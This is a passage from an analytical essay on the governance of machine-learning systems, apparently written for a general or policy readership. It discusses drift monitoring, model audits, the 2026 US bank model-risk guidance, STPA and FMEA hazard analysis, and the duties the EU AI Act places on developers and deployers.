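Banks often monitor drift with the population stability index, which compares the expected share of cases in each group, *e*, with the actual share, *a*. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) over all groups. Both factors are positive when a group's share is larger than expected and negative when it is smaller, so no term is negative and changes in different groups cannot cancel out. The index is zero when every share matches its expected value. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action.

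Suppose half the bank's unusual payments fell into the lowest risk group when the team built the model, and the share has since dropped to 40%.

| Risk group | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06, too low to raise an alarm. Yet the highest-risk group has grown from 2,000 payments a day to 3,000, and the analysts can still check only 2,000. They must either leave 1,000 high-risk payments unchecked each day or spend less time on each one. If the medium-risk group stayed the same size, the highest-risk group would have to reach almost 3,300 payments a day before the index passed 0.1.

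The mistake is to treat a general statistical threshold as a measure of the consequences for the bank. An engineer could easily add a second alarm for more than 2,000 high-risk payments a day, but would need to understand how the analysts work to know that this number matters. The model's data doesn't include that information.

The index also cannot detect every loss of accuracy. If fraudsters learn to make payments that the model ranks as low risk, the share of payments in each group may barely change while the model misses more fraud. As with Bank A's filter, the bank would notice only by checking a sample of the payments the model ranked low. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to running machine learning systems notes that models can fail silently in ways that ordinary data pipelines do not. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) told fellow engineers that people outside the organisation are often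 the first to detect an incident.

### Model cards and internal audits

Engineers have also tried to make models easier for others to check. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and its performance for different groups of people. A card for the fraud model might warn against using it to decide who gets a loan. The warning can help only if the developer foresees the misuse and the user reads the card.

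Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues went further in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), proposing that organisations audit their own systems in five stages before release. The auditors first define the scope of the audit, including the system's intended effects and the principles it should respect. They then map who is involved in building the system and who could be affected by it. They collect documents such as model cards, test the system for the risks they have identified, and reflect on whether the organisation should change or abandon it. The framework is broader than model engineering because an audit could conclude that a working model should not be used. Internal auditors can see code and records that outsiders cannot, but they depend on the organisation to act on the problems they find.

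Both ideas have counterparts in the rules for American banks, which moved in 2026 towards leaving more to each bank. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said that internal audit should assess the whole framework for managing models, and that documentation should allow someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. Its replacement, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, only calls adequate documentation helpful, and describes the role of internal audit where a bank includes it in managing its models. A bank could follow the new guidance with much less documentation and no internal audit of its models. The new guidance gives no figures on how many banks have adequate documentation or audit their models internally.

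### What became of the American bank guidance

For fifteen years, the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, was the most developed official version of this view. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. The supervisors used "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow when a model is wrong or when people misuse or misunderstand a sound one. Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed.

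On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework. The new guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of effective challenge and the warning that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. It also encourages developers to seek input from users. But it is less demanding in several ways:

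| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and practical constraints |
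| Validation | Generally by staff with no responsibility for the model or stake in it | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |

The agencies justify the changes by pointing to differences between banks. A practice that works at one bank may not work at another that has different risks or uses the same model differently. This is a reasonable argument against making a small bank validate a simple model every year, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require this. It is a less convincing argument for narrowing the definition of harm. A fraud model that leads a bank to investigate innocent customers may harm them even if it costs the bank very little money.

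The new guidance also weakens the claim that authorities can require good engineering. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced it to national banks, supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering, the task for which Bank A used machine learning. The agencies have chosen not to make these controls binding, though they could do so in future.

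Other officials still want examiners to look closely at models. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for classifying risk. However, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that two of the three federal agencies had directed their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. An examiner who follows that instruction has less reason to ask what happened to a few hundred wrongly suspected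 customers.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to those systems. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and internal audit, but the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

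### Testing the use as well as the model

The main objection to this view, raised by Wolters, is that an automated release tests the model and not its use. Kästner (2025) accepts this objection in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for software engineers. In the chapter *Safety*, Kästner writes that developers cannot assure safety by analysing only the model, and should treat every model as an unreliable component. Kästner illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety with Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time could make even a tank with thinner walls safer.

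Similarly, the bank could spend a year making its fraud model slightly more accurate, or it could prevent analysts from blocking a customer's account before hearing from the customer. The second measure limits the damage from the errors that remain, but a team whose only targets are accuracy and stability has little reason to consider it.

Defenders of disciplined engineering can reply that engineers also know how to test how people use a model. According to Kästner, the American Food and Drug Administration requires makers of new smart medical devices to show that the model is reliable on test data, that the whole product is safe and effective in a clinical trial, and that they followed good engineering processes. The bank could run a comparable trial by giving the new ranking to a random half of its analysts. It could then compare how often each half suspected innocent customers, how long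 they took and how often they overruled the model. Kästner also suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a live system to test whether the safeguards around the model work.

This reply rebuts the claim that engineering controls can only test models. But it also changes what "disciplined model engineering" means. The team has to decide in advance which harms to measure, and it can't identify those harms from the model's accuracy or drift statistics.

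Trials are also bad at detecting rare harms. Suppose one decision in every 10,000 leads to a serious wrongful accusation. If such cases occur independently, a trial of 5,000 decisions has a 61% chance of including none. The bank would need about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of including at least one, and it would have to recognise the accusation as wrongful during the trial. Some effects appear only at full scale. Fraudsters may not bother to adapt to a model that handles 5% of payments, and analysts who study each case carefully during a trial may rush when the whole workload arrives.

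### Which vulnerabilities the controls reach

These controls are most useful against bias and error, provided the organisation has reliable outcomes to compare with the predictions and is willing to test groups separately. They also work well against dynamic change when the organisation learns those outcomes quickly. A bank may learn within days that a payment was fraudulent, because the customer complains, but it may never learn that a payment it ignored was money laundering.

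Written requirements and early input from users can prevent misspecification such as a model that doesn't fit anyone's work. They protect less well when everyone involved agrees on the wrong goal. A validator who checked the health model against its stated target, future costs, could have approved it.

Model engineering can address interpretation and adaptation only if the team tests and monitors what people do. Under the 2026 guidance, it is good practice to analyse a model further before extending it to a new purpose, but someone first has to notice that the purpose has changed. Performative behaviour is even harder to address, though a staged release can reveal some of it. For example, a police force could introduce a model in some districts and compare them with the rest, but it would need a measure of crime other than arrests.

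The controls on downstream impact and accountability mostly apply only within the organisation. A bank can use an inventory to see which of its models depend on one another, and version records to see who approved a release. Neither will correct a false suspicion that the bank has already reported to the authorities, or give the customer a way to challenge it.

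## The view that the whole system must be analysed for hazards

Engineers can test how people use a model, but only for harms they have thought of in advance. Leveson, Dobbe, and Kroll and colleagues want organisations to look for possible harms systematically, ideally before anyone builds a model. A team starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards through the people, programs and rules that could cause them.

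### Safety as a control problem

Testing the parts of a system one at a time misses some harms. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in the Netherlands in which a citizen kept suffering from wrong government decisions. When officials brought together everyone who handled the citizen's data, they found that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the organisation that had issued it.

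Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Losses occur when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, engineer Theo Klein calls this "a control problem, not a failure problem". Klein contrasts it with the usual outage investigation, which traces a chain of events back to a single root cause.

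The limits are safety constraints, which are rules the system must always obey so that a hazard cannot arise. Delfos and colleagues borrow Leveson's example of a passenger train, which must not move while a door is open. If the train's design enforces this rule, the passengers' safety does not depend on the driver remembering it. Procedures, laws and a habit of reporting problems can also act as controls. After the fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Dobbe suggested two constraints. Either the car must be able to detect predictable obstacles such as a crossing lorry, or drivers must be able to use the system only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

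Someone or something has to enforce each constraint. Leveson calls this person, program or organisation a controller, and Dobbe lists four things that it needs:

- a goal, including the constraints it must respect;
- the power to change what happens;
- a correct model of the process, meaning an understanding of how the process behaves and responds;
- feedback that reveals the actual state of the process.

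These conditions help diagnose a weak safeguard. Bank B's marketing analyst knew the goal and could hold back a list of customers, but received only customer numbers. Stricter instructions to check the selection would have achieved nothing, because the analyst had no feedback about it. Delfos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to citizens, whom some Dutch officials described as a check on government algorithms. Most citizens do not know the risks or understand the systems, and they have few means of intervening, so telling them that an algorithm exists does not make them effective controllers.

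According to Leveson, accidents often happen because the controller's model of the process is wrong. Suppose a caseworker thinks a fraud score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud, when it means only that the case ranks above 80% of the others. The caseworker could follow every instruction and still accuse many innocent people.

Managers, regulators and legislators are controllers too. Each level sets constraints for the level below and needs reports on whether those constraints work. A regulator that never learns about wrongful accusations is in much the same position as the caseworker.

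### The four steps of STPA

STPA is Leveson's procedure for finding hazards in these control relations. Bank A's alert filter, the model that selects which alerts the bank's analysts see, can illustrate STPA's four steps. The roles in this example come from Dobbe and Wolters's interviews, but the hazards, scenarios and constraint are hypothetical, and the study does not report that the bank carried out such an analysis.

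The safety team first lists losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that the bank reports an innocent customer to the authorities. The corresponding hazard is that staff treat a customer as suspicious solely because of an alert. Another loss is that a criminal keeps laundering money, which can happen if a genuine alert never reaches an investigator.

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. At Bank A, the data scientists control the filter, which controls which alerts the analysts see. The analysts decide whether to refer a customer to another department for further review, and the bank reports customers it still considers suspicious. For each decision in this chain, the team looks for feedback to whoever made it. The data scientists receive the rate of false alarms. The team would also ask whether anyone examines the alerts the filter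 holds back, and whether analysts learn the outcome of their referrals. Google, which teaches STPA to its engineers, often finds missing or inadequate feedback when it introduces the method to a new team.

The third step is to consider how each decision could be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts for this, and the table shows them applied to an analyst's decision to refer a customer.

| How a decision can be unsafe | Example at the bank |
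|---|---|
| Nobody makes it when it is necessary | The analyst dismisses an alert about a customer who is laundering money |
| Someone makes it when it is harmful | The analyst refers an innocent customer because of the alert alone |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The analyst refers the customer before reading the transactions behind the alert |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A mark of suspicion stays on the customer's file after the review finds nothing wrong |

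Finally, the team writes loss scenarios that explain why someone might act in these ways. Suppose the filter raises the share of genuine alerts from 5% to 20%. Analysts would notice a large improvement and might start to trust the alerts, although four in five would still concern innocent customers. Their model of the process would then be wrong. They might also lack feedback because they never hear about mistaken referrals, or lack a goal that includes protecting customers because their managers criticise them for missing criminals but never for referring innocent people.

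A safety constraint could address all of these scenarios by barring analysts from referring a customer until they have recorded evidence of suspicion from a source other than the model. The bank's software could enforce this by keeping the referral option disabled until an analyst enters the evidence. A hurried analyst might type the same sentence every time, so the team would have to add the constraint to its diagram and decide who checks the entries.

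The constraint might also lead analysts to dismiss more real criminals. STPA can reveal this conflict before anyone is harmed, but the bank still has to decide how much risk of one loss it will accept to reduce the risk of the other.

### Scoring each failure instead

Many engineers use an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which NASA has applied to the space shuttle. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) compares its steps with those of STPA. In FMEA, a team lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process and identifies how each could fail. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

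A single number makes it easy to set priorities, but it can hide important differences. Suppose some alerts reach the analysts without any transactions attached. The team might score this failure 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, because it is a nuisance that happens often and is easy to notice. A false report to the authorities might score 8, 1 and 6. Both products are 48, although the first failure wastes a few minutes and the second could lead to someone losing their bank account.

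The scores may also be little more than guesses. A researcher who assessed social and ethical risks for a technology company told Rismani and colleagues that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Raising the false report's likelihood score from 1 to 9 would increase its priority number from 48 to 432.

Kroll and colleagues raise a related objection to multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 innocent customer in 100, and an analyst overlooks 1 wrong flag in 100. Multiplying these rates gives 1 innocent customer in 10,000 with a wrong flag that the analyst overlooks. But if the same unusual pattern of income misleads both the model and the analyst, their mistakes will coincide, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

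A team can also apply FMEA to a process that includes people, and a careful team might well list "analyst relies on the alert alone" as a failure. STPA can produce a long list of scenarios with no obvious order of importance. The practitioners in the study by Rismani and colleagues considered the two methods complementary. The researchers did not test which finds more hazards, and called for studies of how well such methods work on machine learning.

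### What Dutch officials left out

System safety would add little if organisations already did the same work under another name. Delfos and colleagues looked for its main ideas in interviews with twelve professionals from ten Dutch public organisations. Six worked for bodies that used machine learning and six for bodies that supervised its use. The interviewers asked broad questions about risks and remedies without explaining system safety.

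The officials had no shortage of concerns beyond the model. They mentioned unclear responsibilities, managers who understood little about machine learning, and a fear of blame that made organisations secretive. One recalled a mistake that had caused a political storm and was still discouraging openness four years later. But Delfos and colleagues found that four elements of system safety were absent from the interviews or received too little emphasis:

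- Explicit safety goals and constraints, which state what the system must never do.
- Attention to systemic causes during design. Officials saw biased data as a problem to correct inside the model, not in the work that had produced the data.
- A safety control structure that sets out what each level of government must enforce and report.
- The tendency of systems to drift towards greater risk as staff forget why a precaution exists or managers look for savings.

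One official's comment on how hard it is to stay critical illustrates the last point: "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?"

The officials' silence on these subjects is weak evidence that their organisations neglected them, because the interviewers did not ask about each element directly and a manager may enforce a safety constraint without calling it one. Delfos and colleagues began with the hypothesis that systems theory suits machine learning, and they acknowledge that their method cannot show it to be the best approach. One of them, Dobbe, had already argued for system safety. The interviews give stronger support to the claim that officials recognise many of the problems than to the claim that STPA would solve them.

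### How many hazards an analysis finds

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether analysts can find hazards in an organisation's work. It adapts preliminary hazard analysis, which is simpler than STPA. In this method, a team lists possible hazards early in a project, rates their likelihood and impact, and proposes remedies.

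The researchers studied recruitment at two organisations, a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. They interviewed three practitioners responsible for human resources, drew a diagram of each recruitment process, and asked the practitioners to check it. Two researchers then separately searched each process for ways it could treat candidates unfairly, and compared their results.

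| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Hazards both researchers found | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards only one researcher found | 8 | 8 |
| Hazards involving generative AI | 1 | 3 |

Most of the hazards came from ordinary human practices. Managers could tailor a job description to a candidate they already preferred, and tired reviewers could judge later applications differently from earlier ones. A much less obvious hazard at the university was that staff could use a language model to write interview questions, which might favour candidates who had practised with the same model. This could happen without any software malfunctioning, and an audit of the language model alone would be unlikely to reveal it, which supports the argument for studying the whole process.

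The number of hazards found also depended on the analyst. At the manufacturer, one researcher found 9 of the 15 hazards and the other found 13. An organisation that relied on the first researcher alone would have missed 40% of them.

Even two analysts probably miss some hazards. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. The same calculation gives about 17 hazards for the manufacturer (9 × 13 ÷ 7) and about 17 for the university, where the researchers found 9 and 11 hazards with 6 in common. The pair would therefore have missed about two hazards at the manufacturer and about three at the university. These estimates assume that the researchers searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Both researchers are likely to miss subtle hazards, so the real numbers are probably higher.

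The practitioners agreed that the hazards were relevant and considered most of the proposed remedies appropriate, although they expected practical obstacles. But Broccia and colleagues carried out the analysis themselves, so the study does not show whether staff could do it on their own. They did not calibrate the ratings of likelihood and impact or measure whether recruitment became fairer.

STPA has more detailed prompts, which might make analysts more consistent. But a team can only examine the people and decisions that it has put in its diagram. If it forgets the department that receives the bank's referrals, it will not discover the omission by following the prompts. The claim in slides from an engineering conference that the method gives a "comprehensive list" of the ways a system can have a loss is therefore too strong (USENIX, 2025).

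Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used STPA on a robot meant to hold patients with reduced upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays. They combined it with a method in which engineers use words such as "early", "late" and "omission" to imagine what could go wrong with each service the robot provides. Many of the hazards came from premature actions, bad timing, or people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken components. The researchers turned these hazards into requirements that make safety depend less on perfect timing by staff and patients. They used the two methods for different parts of the problem, so the study does not show which is better. Because the robot was a research prototype, the study also cannot show whether the requirements prevent injuries in a working clinic.

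None of these methods can replace tests of the model. An STPA team may identify the danger that a filter holds back genuine alerts, but the team needs data to find out how often this happens. Hazard analysis is more useful for interpretation, downstream impact and accountability, because the team has to trace who receives an output, what they believe about it and who can correct a mistake. It can also cover performative behaviour if the team's diagram includes the people who might react to the model, such as fraudsters. Adaptation and dynamic change are harder to cover because an analysis describes the system as it was at the time, so someone has to repeat the work when staff or circumstances change.

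### The cost of doing it well

The best-known figures on how much work STPA takes in software come from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a pilot study that Google published in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Assuming each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took five person-months, which is little work if it prevents four major incidents.

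However, the engineers made this judgement in hindsight, when they could already know which defects had mattered. The pilot also had no comparison group, and two good engineers who spent five months reviewing the service another way might have found the same defects. And an outage is easier to recognise than a wrongful accusation, because users and automatic alarms quickly draw attention to it.

Google has nevertheless continued to invest in STPA. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) presents it as a way to make the company's services more resilient after earlier methods had already made failures rare. Google says that growing complexity led it to re-examine its beliefs about why incidents occur. In March 2026, one of its engineers helped to teach an exercise on software outages at a workshop for STPA practitioners (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard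 Analysis Practice*). Because Google counts its outages carefully and has good reason to drop a method that does not help, its continued investment is some evidence that STPA improves reliability, but not that it helps with other kinds of hazard.

People also need training, and Google found it very difficult to teach them to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. A diagram of Bank A that showed only "the bank" and "the customer" would reveal nothing, while one that showed every database query would be impossible to analyse.

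Rismani and colleagues looked at whether technology companies would accept this kind of work. In the summer of 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and about ten minutes of discussion followed.

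The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work, which they described as inconsistent and short of time. They were less confident that their employers would adopt either method. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and that companies might have to hire an entirely new type of person. Others were willing to explore STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of what it delivered.

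These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and the interviews left too little time for proper feedback on the loss scenarios. The study can identify obstacles to adoption but cannot show that the methods work. Two of its authors, Kroll and Smart, later wrote *Unsafe at any AUC* with others, so the two works are not independent support for the same view. Rismani and colleagues also cite a less favourable study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

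A shorter workshop might be enough for some organisations. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka's *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling* describes a method they developed at Oxford for health and social care. Participants receive eleven cards, each describing a problem such as a disrupted workflow or a mismatch between the model's objective and the staff's. They rate how likely and severe each problem would be in their own project, then plan what to do about the worst ones.

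The researchers tried the workshop with 26 practitioners at two English organisations, an adult social services department and a network of primary care practices. The workshop exposed some basic gaps in communication. One person involved in the primary care project had never met with a clinical team using the tool, and was surprised by the team's criticisms. At the social services department, two participants later said they had discussed the planned measures in other meetings.

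The workshop was less successful as a method of analysis. Participants found the rating scale arbitrary and struggled to agree on scores. Many felt the ready-made list of remedies discouraged new ideas, and the researchers revised it. The primary care staff had time for only three of the eleven problems and planned no remedies, which led one of them to say the exercise "got everyone riled up and then went away". Reinmund and colleagues interviewed 11 of the 26 participants, only two of them from primary care, and had no control group. Their results suggest that a short workshop can start a necessary conversation, but not that it can find hazards as thoroughly as months of analysis.

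### People in a control diagram

STPA began as a method for engineered systems, and some of its concepts fit social life badly. Unlike a valve, a benefit claimant may distrust the office, misunderstand a letter, or have good reasons to hide information. An ethicist told Rismani and colleagues that anyone who draws such a system will be "choosing proxies for social phenomena and they're going to be insufficient". Other practitioners doubted that they could draw a control structure for diffuse harms such as ecological damage.

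A crude diagram can still be useful if it reveals a missing complaint channel, but a team might mistake it for a full account of the people in it. Interviews with claimants would help correct this but make the analysis slower and more expensive.

The choice of losses is a more serious difficulty. STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, so someone has to decide who the stakeholders are. Bank A's staff were concerned with wasted time and missed criminals. If they had carried out an STPA without customers or civil society groups, they might have listed only those losses and produced a thorough analysis that left out harm to innocent customers.

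Outside participation is a remedy only if it influences decisions. Kroll and colleagues cite an empirical study of the American AI industry, which found that companies mostly sought commercially relevant concerns, began consultations late, and rarely included people affected by a product they did not use. Such consultation would do little to correct the list of losses.

Hazard analysis also helps little when the purpose of a system is in dispute. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA might make such software marginally safer, but it could not establish whether anyone should automate that judgement.

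### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A perfect analysis prevents nothing if managers ignore it. Kroll and colleagues reviewed earlier disasters and drew six lessons about organisations, which they believe the AI industry has yet to learn:

- Organisations underestimate risk. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that cold could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, but this knowledge did not stop the launch.
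- Incentives can defeat safety work. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem on its 737 MAX.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost it in an accident.
- Staff hide bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's own test revealed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
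- Safe components do not make a safe system. Kroll and colleagues attribute the Chernobyl disaster to interactions between parts and procedures, not to any single component.
- Designers and managers pass responsibility to operators and users. After an Uber test car killed a person with a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

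These cases show how an organisation can know about a danger and still do nothing. They are less useful for predicting which organisations will cause harm. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preconditions of disaster are common in information technology. If most companies are rushed and dislike bad news, these traits do not help predict which ones will have a disaster. A comparison with similar organisations that avoided accidents would be stronger evidence.

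The usual remedy is a safety culture, in which staff look for problems, report them without fear and expect managers to respond. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a culture the way they install software. Some companies appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. Genuine dissent may not be enough either. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but lacked the power to stop it.

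STPA could become a formality too. Dutch officials told Delfos and colleagues that checklists can make people "stop thinking" about safety. A team under pressure could fill in the four prompts for every decision and still launch the system unchanged.

Kroll and colleagues see a partial solution in the way large technology companies manage outages. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds this limit, the team delays new features until the service is stable. Managers can often overrule the delay, but they have to explain why in a written review. Engineers don't have to win an argument each time they see a problem, because the organisation has already agreed how to respond.

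A benefits office could similarly agree to suspend a fraud model if reviewers find more than a certain number of wrongful accusations. But it should not treat that number as acceptable, because system safety aims to avoid defined losses entirely, whereas an error budget permits some failure. The incentives also differ, since a technology company loses money and customers in an outage, while a wrongful accusation mainly harms the person accused. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

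### A trial that could settle the matter

Supporters of hazard analysis can point to aviation and other industries that have used it and become much safer. But Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering succeeded in medical devices and cars alongside new regulation and changes in how companies worked. The history of these industries therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the analysis itself.

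An experiment could test whether STPA finds more hazards than the alternatives. Researchers would give the same system to many teams and randomly assign each team to use STPA, FMEA or an ordinary discussion, with equal training and time. Experts who did not know which method each team had used would then judge the hazards it listed. The experiment would also show how much results vary between teams using the same method.

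To find out whether hazard analysis reduces harm, researchers would need a larger trial. Suppose a group of municipalities is about to introduce a model that selects benefit claimants for fraud investigations. Half of the offices, chosen at random, would carry out an STPA before launch. The others would spend as much time and money on their usual checks, so that extra attention could not explain a difference. A year later, independent reviewers would examine a random sample of investigations from every office and count those that had no reasonable basis. Complaints would be a less reliable measure, because an office that followed an STPA recommendation to make complaining easier might receive more of them while treating people better.

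Such a trial is feasible but fairly large. If 2% of investigations were baseless under the usual checks and STPA halved that share, reviewers would need to examine about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That figure assumes the cases are independent, but cases from the same office tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per office and *ρ* measures how similar they are. With 100 cases per office and a *ρ* of 0.01, the sample roughly doubles, to about 4,600 cases from 47 offices in each group.

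The researchers should also record which recommendations each office carried out. Otherwise, if the two groups did equally well, nobody could tell whether the STPA teams had missed the important hazards or managers had ignored their advice.

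## The view that binding duties and outside scrutiny are needed

Even a thorough hazard analysis protects people only if managers commission it and act on its findings. Regulators, consumer organisations and rights groups doubt that enough managers will do this voluntarily, because most of the losses fall on people outside the managers' organisations. They argue that those people need enforceable rights and independent checks on the systems that affect them.

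### Why organisations neglect other people's losses

The argument holds even if managers are not callous. Suppose a benefits office could prevent ten wrongful fraud accusations a year by spending €50,000 on better checks. Each accusation costs the office €1,000 in administration and costs the family €20,000. The office would spend €50,000 to save itself €10,000, so the checks look like a waste of money. With the families' losses included, the checks would save €210,000. Legislators can close this gap by requiring the checks or by making the office compensate the families.

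Bank A was in a similar position. It wanted fewer false alerts mainly to save its analysts' time, and better engineering would have served the same goal.

Rights groups add that people cannot defend themselves against a decision they do not understand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, makes this point about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview supports legislation for a related reason, that it can be hard to establish whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or a public benefit, and older laws do not deal with this well enough. Benefit claimants also cannot switch to another provider, as dissatisfied bank customers may be able to.

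These are good reasons for outside pressure, but a particular law may still fail to provide it if its duties miss the important hazards or go unenforced.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to impose binding duties. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Because the Act defines high risk mostly by use, a model that is high-risk when it screens job applicants can be almost unregulated when used for something else.

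Probably neither project at the two Dutch banks would count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include marketing emails. Its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and a bank looking for money launderers is not a law enforcement authority. A model could therefore trigger a serious investigation of one of Bank A's customers even though most of the Act would not apply to the model.

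Developers, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life. They must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. *Article 9*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires them to test systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The data governance rules require them to use relevant and representative data and examine it for bias. They must design the system so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it. After selling it, they must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

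The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and alert the developer and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with financial-services rules on internal governance, so the Act adds little to what they must already do on monitoring.

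Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* text applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment describes the deployer's process, the groups it may affect, the harms they could suffer, the human oversight, and the arrangements for complaints. The deployer sends the results to the supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

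This duty comes closer to a hazard analysis than any other in the Act, because it starts with the people affected and the process around the model. But a deployer can fulfil it without consulting any of those people or asking who would receive the feedback needed to notice a mistake.

| Vulnerability | Most relevant duties | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Risk management; fundamental rights assessment | Whether the system has the right goal |
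| Bias and error | Data governance; testing | Bias tests by deployers |
| Interpretation | Human oversight; staff training | How often reviewers actually catch mistakes |
| Performative behaviour | Checks for bias when outputs become later inputs | People who change their behaviour to satisfy or evade the model |
| Adaptation | Use according to instructions; analysis of foreseeable misuse | Workarounds that nobody reports |
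| Dynamic change | Monitoring by developers and deployers | Changes outside what the instructions tell deployers to monitor |
| Downstream impact | Reports of serious incidents | Errors that spread into other organisations' records |
| Accountability | Notice, explanation and complaint | A right to have the decision corrected |

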